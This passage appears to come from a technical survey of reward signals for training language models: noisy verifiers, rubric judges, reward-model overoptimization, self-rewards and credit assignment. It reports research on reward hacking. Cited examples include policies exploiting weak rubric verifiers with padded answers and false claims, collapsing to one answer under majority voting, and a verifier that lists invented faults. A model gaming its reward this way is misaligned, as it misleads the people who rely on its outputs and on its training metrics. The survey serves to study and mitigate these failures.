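Most proposed corrections estimate how often the verifier errs and adjust the rewards or the update accordingly, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes. The version by El Mansouri and colleagues recovered part of the loss from independent flips, but a related method brought no consistent improvement when Zhu and Kang tried it with half the labels wrong. That method needs the error rate to be the same for every question, and the rate doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Four other variants of GRPO,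 which change the clipping, the choice of prompts or the scaling of the update, did no better, and all five finished 3.1 to 7.3 percent below clean training. On the database queries, models trained with the error-rate correction finished 5.1 to 16.3 percent behind those trained on corrected examples.

Repairing the verifier has worked better. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy reached 54.5 percent when researchers corrected a rule-based checker's false negatives, and 51.8 percent without the correction. According to Plesner and colleagues, a small language model rechecked the answers that the checker had rejected. The gain is modest, but it came from correcting errors that a real checker makes. Rechecking only rejected answers can't catch false positives, however, and may add some.

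*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* proposes training the policy only to avoid rejected answers and treating accepted ones as unlabelled, for cases where rejections are more reliable than acceptances. For example, a failed unit test usually proves that a program has a bug, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the program is correct. The method doesn't require known error rates and never directly rewards a false positive. However, a rejection doesn't identify a better answer, so the probability taken from one wrong answer may go to another.

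The training record would contain the same prompts, answers and rewards whether every answer the verifier accepted was right or a third of them were wrong, so more data from the same verifier can't distinguish the two cases. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only this record is guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making right answers less likely.

They therefore add audits, in which a more reliable source checks some of the accepted answers. An extra term in each update uses the results to make wrongly accepted answers less likely and right answers more likely. This works if the term is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards the errors. In their experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward had been rising while correctness fell, and auditing only some of the answers was enough to reverse the decline.

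## Judges and rubrics for work without an answer key

An essay, a piece of medical advice or a research plan has no answer key, and no program can run it to see whether it works. Developers can still reward such work by training a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and a network learns to give every answer a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

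probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This has the same form as the Elo formula, with answers in place of players. Developers can also skip the human comparisons and prompt an existing language model to judge answers, either by grading one at a time or by choosing the better of two.

A rubric gives the judge more guidance. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that evaluators can check separately and reproducibly. Some rubrics ask for a separate score on each dimension of quality, such as clarity, and the most detailed consist of yes-or-no questions. The paper describes a shift towards such criteria, which happened partly because a single overall score gives little idea of why an answer succeeded or failed.

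### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a pregnant woman asks why a blood test shows mild anaemia. The rubric below is invented except for its first criterion, which comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). Positive weights mark things the answer should contain, and negative weights mark faults.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that plasma increases more than red cells, which dilutes the blood | 5 |
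| Lists at least three symptoms of anaemia | 3 |
| Advises the reader to consult a healthcare provider | 2 |
| Makes a false medical claim | −5 |

A language model reads the answer and decides whether each criterion holds. The reward is then

(weights of desired properties present + sizes of the weights of faults avoided) / (sum of the sizes of all weights)

One answer explains that blood volume rises in pregnancy, mentions tiredness and pale skin, recommends seeing a doctor and makes no false claims. A strict verifier credits only the last two criteria, for a reward of (2 + 5)/15 = 0.47. A lenient verifier might accept "blood volume rises" for the first criterion and two symptoms for the second, raising the reward to 1.

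A second answer meets all three positive criteria but also contains a false claim. Even under the strict verifier, it earns (5 + 3 + 2)/15 = 0.67 and beats the first answer. GRPO would then reinforce the whole answer, including the false claim. Unlike a lenient verifier, the strict one applies the rubric correctly, but the result may still be bad because of how the rubric weights coverage relative to accuracy.

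### How selection finds overrated answers

When a rubric is used only to grade a fixed set of answers, mistakes in applying it add noise to the results. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that when a rubric is used in training, any systematic mistake becomes an incentive for the policy.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a policy writes a good answer 49 percent of the time, a mediocre one 49 percent and a bad one 2 percent. The answers' true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the judge scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Its scores partly depend on a feature that is unrelated to quality and strongest in the bad answer. The judge ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks reliable at first.

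Suppose the policy now writes n answers and we keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n selection. The selected answer's average quality is 0.74 when n = 1 and 0.84 when n = 4. But the bad answer gets the highest score whenever it appears, and it is more likely to appear as n grows. At n = 19 the selected answer is slightly worse on average than one picked at random, and at n = 100 its average quality is 0.47.

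### The rise and fall of true quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in language models. Human grading would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and then optimised a policy against the smaller models.

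They measured how far optimisation had moved the policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for n = 2 and 3.6 for n = 100. The gain in true quality closely followed

best-of-n selection: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. In each formula, a sets the initial benefit of optimisation, and b sets how quickly the judge's errors cancel it.

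The slope of the first curve is a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The gain is zero at twice that distance, and beyond that the policy is worse than the starting model. A reward model with the same a and half the b doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs.

The distance d grows so slowly with n that quality under best-of-n selection declines gently after its peak. If quality peaked at n = 100, losing the whole gain would take about 5 million answers per prompt. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Without a penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run can pass the peak if it continues long enough.

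Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000. They also found that larger reward models had a smaller b, and that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping early. True quality peaked at almost the same KL distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

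Gao and colleagues attribute this downturn mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. If the judge's score were instead true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, true quality would keep rising with the score, only more slowly, and there would be no downturn. Their experiment leaves out the further problem that human labels may not reflect what people actually want.

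### What later work added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the number of human comparisons affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

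√min(log M, K)

Moving further from the starting model stops helping once K reaches about log M. The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. That 500-fold increase raises √log M by only 40 percent. √log M fitted the peak gain well, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models.

The trend held when random noise changed 33.6 percent of the labels. Each wrong label stayed wrong throughout training, but the errors did not systematically favour one kind of answer, so the reward model could average over them. The noise was also milder than that percentage suggests, because labels were most likely to flip when two answers were nearly equal in quality. The result therefore provides little evidence about annotators who share a bias, such as a preference for confident prose.

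### Why rare, huge errors are worse

How far selection can safely go depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines an error distribution as heavy-tailed if the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose right answers have a true quality of 1 and wrong ones 0, both are equally common, and the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error. An answer that scores 10 is then either right with an error of 9 or wrong with an error of 10. The table shows how likely it is to be right under three error distributions, the first two light-tailed and the third heavy-tailed.

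| Distribution of errors | Right, if the score is 10 | Right, if the score is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviation 1) | over 99.99% | almost 100% |
| Laplace (scale 1) | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t (3 degrees of freedom) | 60% | 51% |

If a judge's errors follow a standard normal distribution, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so a high score is strong evidence of a right answer. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, the two are almost equally likely, and an extreme score is mostly evidence that the judge made an extreme mistake.

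*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for best-of-n selection when true quality is bounded and errors are independent of it. As n grows, quality approaches the best possible with normal errors and levels off with Laplace errors. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the average without selection. That fall can come late, since quality was still rising for one mildly heavy-tailed distribution at n = 512, the largest n simulated.

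A KL penalty offers little protection against heavy-tailed reward errors. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's answers triggers a scoring error that adds 10,000 points. A policy that gives such an answer once in a thousand times gains about 10 points of average reward, even if its other answers don't improve, and its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, some policy can reach any average reward while staying as close to the starting model as one likes. Best-of-n selection avoids this failure for a broad class of reward distributions, according to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026).

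The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. A rubric score between 0 and 1 also rules out unlimited errors. But neither fact is enough if the judge's scores vary more for wrong answers than for right ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the case where both sets of scores are normally distributed and right answers have the higher average. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

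n = exp(gap² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

where the gap is the difference between the two averages. If the gap is 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, this happens at about 23 answers. With 1.2 instead of 1.4, it takes about 270,000. Accuracy eventually falls towards zero in both cases, but in the second nobody is likely to draw enough answers to notice.

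Real reward models often do better than these warnings suggest. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. Failures among the highest-scoring answers were rare, and all were in code generation. However, all the tasks in the study had checkable answers, and 32 answers are too few to reveal very rare errors.

### Weak and strong rubric verifiers

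Mahmoud and colleagues studied both problems from the anaemia example: a verifier that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that leaves something out. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies regraded the answers with the same rubrics.

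Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent in both subjects. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the verifier's newly credited criteria all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Medicine, rejected by the panel | Science, rejected by the panel |
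|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The pattern was the same on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, where the score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score reached 31.9 percent and stayed near that level. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier in much the same way, so a more capable policy did not solve the problem.

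The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of mistake:

- In 36.0 percent, the verifier gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, such as listing two symptoms when the rubric asked for three.
- In 34.6 percent, it credited something the answer only implied, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- In 29.4 percent, it accepted a related but different claim, such as "blood volume rises" for the more specific point about plasma and red cells.

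The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but both made all three kinds, in almost the same proportions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without an outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak verifier's reward did not indicate when to stop training. The untrained model could already write much better answers when it saw the rubric. The panel scored it 0.75 with the medical rubrics and 0.25 without them. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the rubrics above 0.38.

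### When the rubric leaves something out

A better verifier cannot supply criteria that the rubric lacks. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of questions when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4 percent when it judged without it.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall rating fell by 1.02. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. The original model also did better overall in the other three runs, though training with the strong verifier roughly halved the gap in medicine and narrowed it even more in science.

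The likely reason is that the rubrics gave about 90 percent of their weight to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and less than 9 percent to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing facts that belong in it. Training raised the share of content criteria met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, which gives 22.5 percent of its weight to avoidance, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these patterns are correlations, and they ran each setting only once.

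The judges without a rubric were not neutral either, because they were instructed to count false claims and mark down padding. No person compared the two models' answers. The experiment is strong evidence that the rubrics omitted qualities the judges cared about when asked, but weaker evidence that patients would have preferred the original model.

### Where rubrics have worked

Rubric training can nevertheless bring real gains. In Rubrics as Rewards (Gunjal and colleagues), a judge sees the whole rubric and gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) used this method as a baseline for training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short stories. The model improved early but soon levelled off, even as its training reward kept rising.

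Their own method adds one criterion every 100 steps, giving the new one half the total weight and dividing the rest among the older ones. A frozen copy of the starting model compares pairs of stories on each active criterion, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They chose the 100-step interval after training models on single criteria. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined, as in the curves of Gao and colleagues.

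| Measure of improvement over the original model | Rubrics as Rewards | Rubric curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Stories preferred by GPT-5.2 on FictionBench | 57.5% | 73.9% |
| Stories preferred by Claude 4.5 Opus on another writing test | 51.7% | 59.2% |
| Gain in HealthBench score | 8.3% | 14.6% |
| Stories preferred by professional annotators | not tested | 70.5% |

The human result is the most convincing because the annotators played no part in training. On FictionBench, most of the improvement came from comparing stories in pairs. Pairwise comparison without the curriculum reached 69.6 percent, while the curriculum with absolute scores reached 55.7 percent. On HealthBench, the curriculum with absolute scores did almost as well as the full method. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria are easier to check one answer at a time, whereas a judge needs a second story to decide whether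 a plot is good.

Experts can also help write the rubric. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria and combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer. This reward differed between attempts in 44 percent of groups, compared with 6.5 percent for a pass-or-fail reward, so GRPO could learn from many more prompts. Two standard measures of search quality improved by up to 6 and 6.7 percent. The evaluation used public questions with known answers, so it showed that the policy found more relevant documents, but not that specialists preferred its queries.

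Yu and colleagues reduced the judge's role for questions about images. Where a criterion had a definite answer, a language model only extracted the relevant value from the response, without seeing the correct one, and a program compared the two. A serious failure on an essential criterion set the content reward to zero, which would stop good coverage from outweighing the false claim in the anaemia example. Across 15 tests, the trained model scored 4.7 points above the original. It beat a model trained with ordinary RLVR by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data.

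### How far experts agree

How closely experts agree limits how well any judge can match them. For creative writing, Motwani and colleagues cite a kappa of about 0.6 among expert raters. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In their own study, all three professional annotators made the same choice in 70.8 percent of comparisons. If the rest were two-to-one splits, a judge that always sided with the majority would match a randomly chosen annotator

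70.8 + (2/3 × 29.2) ≈ 90 percent of the time

No judge that gives one verdict per comparison could do better. People can also agree and be wrong, especially about answers from a policy trained to win their approval.

Medical and science experts do not fully agree on individual criteria either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several models' verdicts with those of experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject, using macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to the criteria experts passed and those they failed. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 percent, within the range reported for agreement between human experts. GPT-OSS-120B, the model the panel was checking, did as well as the panel members, with 80 percent in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 percent in medicine and 75 percent in science.

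The scores of the verifier that training exploited heavily and the one it exploited much less thus differed by four to six points. The experts had graded ordinary answers by older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained against either verifier, so these scores have the same weakness as a J measured before training.

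## Rewards a model gives itself

Expert judgments and detailed rubrics are expensive, and they become harder to obtain as models approach the experts' level. Some researchers therefore compute the reward from the model's own output. These methods use no outside check, whereas self-play still relies on the rules of a game or a code interpreter to determine the result.

With majority voting, the policy answers a question many times, and every attempt that matches the most common answer earns a reward of 1. A confidence reward uses the probabilities the policy assigned to the tokens in its answer, for example their average log-probability. It suits programming, where two correct programs can look so different that votes are hard to count. In self-grading, the model judges its own finished answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, describes a version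 for tasks that are hard to verify, in which reinforcement learning trains one network both to write answers and to grade them against rubrics. According to the report, this requires only a small, varied set of human annotations.

### Two questions under majority voting

Suppose a policy answers question A correctly in 60 percent of attempts. On question B, 30 percent of its attempts are correct, 45 percent give the same wrong answer, and the other 25 percent are scattered among other answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) work out how majority voting changes these percentages. Fully optimising the policy against one vote multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Error-free rewards multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. A real update moves the policy only part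 of the way. The table assumes that each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer.

| Round | A: right answer | B: shared wrong answer | B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 62% | 21% |
| 2 | 86% | 77% | 13% |
| 3 | 92% | 87% | 7% |
| 4 | 96% | 93% | 4% |

With more rounds, the policy always answers A correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to B. Its average accuracy on the two questions rises from 45 to 50 percent, while its average reward rises from 52.5 to 100 percent. The accuracy gain comes entirely from A and ends once the policy answers A correctly every time.

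On question B, the vote rejects every right attempt and accepts 45 of every 70 wrong ones, so J is −0.64. This has the same effect as a misprint in an answer key, except that the misprint always matches the policy's most common mistake.

He et al. prove that if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its share, that share approaches 100 percent. Attempts that reach this answer keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model, while the probability of all other attempts approaches zero. Researchers call this sharpening, because the model gives its most common answer more reliably but never learns a new one. The analysis also applies to confidence rewards, which likewise depend only on the probabilities the model already assigns.

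The majority can change early on, when a few lucky samples may decide the vote. On question B, the right answer wins the vote about a quarter of the time with 16 attempts and about 8 percent of the time with 64. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how answers compete on multiple-choice questions. They counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95 percent. In the sets they kept training for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched to another answer.

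*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions on which the majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. Voting is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where true answers are also hardest to obtain.

### Early gains, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested majority voting on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each step, the model made 32 attempts at each of 16 problems. The researchers trained it separately on three collections: 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, 919 from past AIME competitions, and DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400. They measured its average accuracy on three other sets of competition problems.

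In all three cases, accuracy roughly doubled at its peak. On MATH and AIME, voting did about as well as training on the true answers. On DAPO, it did as well at first, but peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75 percent of the level that training on the true answers eventually reached, and then declined. Accuracy also eventually declined when training on MATH continued for more than two passes through the data.

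As accuracy fell, the reward jumped and the policy moved sharply away from the starting model. It wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. Because its answers always matched each other, it earned the maximum reward.

Three remedies helped:

- The researchers could stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on 1 percent of the DAPO problems, for which they used the true answers.
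- When they took the votes once, from the starting model, and kept them fixed, training was more stable and reached a similar level.
- Training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse and did about as well as training on the true answers to the whole set. The size of the majority was enough to identify easy problems, so this needed no answer key.

Coin-flip rewards had raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, so part of the early gains from voting probably didn't depend on the votes being right.

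### One answer for every problem

Sharpening the policy's answers to each question separately cannot explain why it gives the same answer to every question, because that would leave it with a different fixed answer to each. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes the shared answer to parameters that all problems share, such as one that makes a particular number more likely as an answer.

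With N training problems, each problem's own parameters receive only 1/N of the training signal, so a larger set takes longer to settle on its separate answers. A shared parameter receives the signal from all of them. While the problems are still undecided, a small random push on that parameter grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. If there are few problems, each settles before the push matters. Above a critical number, the push carries them all to one answer. That number is roughly

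N = ln(1/δ)/(λ²G)

where δ is the size of the first random push, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer, and G is larger for less confident starting models.

Ding tested this on a small network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory's predictions for individual runs were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

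Larger models show a similar dependence on the number of problems. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but accuracy collapsed with 512 or more. Those limits probably don't apply to every kind of task. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 64 multiple-choice questions, and its answers to most of them settled on the same letter. A large enough bonus for varied answers prevented this. Ding tried a bonus for spreading answers evenly in the small network, but the problems collapsed in a different way and accuracy still fell.

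Majority voting is safer on small sets, so it suits test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer. When He and colleagues did this with 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and stayed up, both on those problems and on a separate competition. However, Shafayat and colleagues found that test-time training gave only limited gains over a majority vote among the untrained model's answers.

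### Confidence rewards fail in other ways

He and colleagues also compared majority voting with four confidence rewards on the full DAPO set. All five helped at first. They then tuned the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts, but performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. The most stable setting lasted about 1,000 steps.

Each run failed in a way that depended on its reward. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 95 percent, a 10-token answer scores 0.60 and a 100-token answer scores 0.006. The policy trained on this reward wrote shorter and shorter answers. Averaging over tokens removes this bias, but repeated text is easy to predict, so policies trained on two such averages began to repeat themselves. Runs that used majority voting or self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token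 probabilities are from uniform, declined more slowly.

In programming, averaging confidence rewards over tokens did not prevent answers from shrinking. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 problems with four such rewards. With one of them, the model scored 16.6 percent on a coding benchmark after 30 steps, compared with 15.4 percent after 100 steps of training with real tests. Scores for all four rewards then levelled off or declined, and the worst fell to 9.3 percent. By step 100, answers had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, while the model trained with tests still wrote about 5,300. Starting with a confidence reward and then switching to real tests was no better than using tests throughout.

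Some models last longer than others before they collapse, and He and colleagues use this difference to predict which models will gain most from ordinary RLVR. Their Model Collapse Step is the step at which fewer than 1 percent of majority-vote rewards match those based on the true answers. Across seven models from three families, a later collapse was associated with a larger gain from training on true answers. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models in full.

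The seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between the three that collapsed early and the four that collapsed late. Finding the step of collapse, as He and colleagues define it, requires true answers, even though the training does not. They nevertheless describe the measure as needing none.

### Help from other problems

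Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that TTRL, an early majority-vote method, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote over 64 answers on MATH-500 from 66.4 to 85.2 percent. Sharpening alone cannot explain this gain, because it could never make a policy do better than its starting majority vote.

They explain this by looking at whole batches. Each update adds up the gradients from many problems, and a problem's own gradient causes less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. The gradients from wrong votes on different problems point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while those from right votes share a direction. Training on questions like A can therefore correct the policy's answer to B.

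One test compared updates from faulty rewards with the update from true answers, using a cosine that is 1 when two updates point the same way. Flipping 20 percent of rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a single rule that favoured short answers over long ones cut it to 0.29. Majority-vote errors behaved like the random flips in all five models tested.

Training still went better with true answers. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B, the two rewards produced these gains on MATH-500:

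| Measure | Majority voting | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | +23.7 points | +26.2 points |
| Accuracy of a vote over 64 answers | +2.6 points | +9.9 points |

Voting achieved 90 percent of the improvement in single answers but only about a quarter of the improvement in the vote, so most of its effect was sharpening, with some real correction. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worse where many problems lead to the same mistake, such as a common misconception, because those errors would accumulate.

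### When checking is easier than producing

A model might recognise that an answer it often gives is wrong. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the improvement in average quality when answers are weighted by a verifier's scores, and the verifier can be the model itself. Suppose the model accepts 90 percent of its right answers to question B and 20 percent of its wrong ones. Of every 100 attempts, it accepts 27 right and 14 wrong, so 66 percent of the accepted answers are right, compared with 30 percent of all attempts. Self-grading would then push the policy towards the right answer, even though voting would push it towards the wrong one.

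He and colleagues trained models to grade their own answers on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, which ask for a calculation that reaches a target number from a few given ones. Checking a solution takes only arithmetic, although finding one takes search. The model's verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising throughout. A 1.7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent. A version without that training succeeded with only one of two grading prompts.

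Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language are much harder to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, to predict the score and list the faults. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score but listing faults that weren't there. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, also on expert judgments, to decide whether the listed faults were real. As scored by the second checker, the quality of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

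At first, when the model had to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to rate the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found errors. Later training weighted its reward 76 percent on the proof and 24 percent on an accurate self-assessment.

### Keeping the judge up to date

As the proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder to find, so the team kept retraining the verifier. To label new proofs, the team had the verifier review each one many times, then ran further checks on whether the reported faults were real. If enough reviews found a confirmed fault, the proof received the low score. If no review found one, the proof counted as correct. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

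If one review has a 10 percent chance of finding an error, 64 independent reviews will all miss it about 0.1 percent of the time. More reviews do not help if the verifier can never detect the error.

In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Experts gave the finished model's proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. The model had written at least 64 proofs per problem, reviewed each 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds, so the score reflects extensive search as well as training. This is the best evidence that a model can keep improving on its own judgments, although human experts had first taught it how to judge.

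Two other attempts show how an updated judge can fall short. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) trained one model to write research reports and choose the rubrics for grading them. The model earned more reward for choosing rubrics that led to consistent reports, but consistent reports can still be bad. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to criticise each step of its own reasoning, which raised the share of errors it detected from 31.6 to 57.3 percent. Using those criticisms as an additional reward brought no robust gains.

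### Answers already in the text

Ordinary text can also supply a reward signal from outside the model. In one method that He and colleagues describe, the policy reasons about a passage and earns a reward if it correctly predicts the next word. If the passage is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a policy that predicts "Sydney" 45 percent of the time and "Canberra" 30 percent of the time would earn rewards only for "Canberra", whereas majority voting would reinforce "Sydney".

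Another method rewards reasoning that makes the actual continuation of a text more likely. If the text continues with "Canberra", and the policy gives that word a probability of 30 percent without reasoning and 60 percent after it, the reasoning has provided one bit of information.

He and colleagues argue that such rewards can grow with the supply of text instead of running out once the model has exhausted what it knows. They did not test this, and their experiments with outside signals covered only the Countdown puzzles, so the case for unlabelled text is weaker than the case for trained judges. The reward also measures agreement with what people wrote, so a model would earn it for predicting a popular misconception but not for a correct continuation in different words.

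## Late rewards and long tasks

A policy rewarded for predicting the next word of a text receives its reward right after each prediction. An agent (a language model that takes actions such as running programs or searching the web) may take thousands of steps before a verifier judges the result. Even a perfectly accurate verdict gives little information about which of those steps mattered.

### One verdict for a thousand decisions

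Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions to repair a program. It deletes a file it needs at action 40, restores it at action 600, and finishes with all the tests passing. GRPO gives every token in the attempt the same positive advantage, so the update reinforces the deletion as much as the restoration. Working out which actions helped or hurt the final result is called credit assignment, and *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as a fundamental bottleneck in training agents.

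In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified planning task in which the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. They prove that, without a KL penalty, a basic policy gradient has the same loss function as training the policy to copy its own successful attempts, including any detours they contain. Only a comparison over many attempts can show that a step such as deleting a file makes success less likely.

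The statistics of noisy rewards give the number of attempts. Let an episode, one attempt from start to verdict, contain T decisions, each of which independently adds an amount with variance v to the final score. The variance of the score is then Tv. To compare two options for one decision whose average effects differ by D, the formula 8s²/D² gives

episodes with each option = 8Tv/D²

Each episode has T steps, so the total number of steps is 8T²v/D². The table uses v = 1 and D = 0.5.

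| Decisions per episode | Episodes with each option | Steps with each option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 320 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 3,200 | 320,000 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 32 million |

The work needed to judge one decision grows with the square of the task's length, so a task ten times as long takes a hundred times as much work. Judging all T decisions in the task does not multiply the work again, because the same episodes provide evidence about each decision as long as the policy varies them independently. The work grows at the same rate with a pass-or-fail reward, but if half the attempts pass and T is large, this reward requires about 1.6 times as many episodes as a detailed score.

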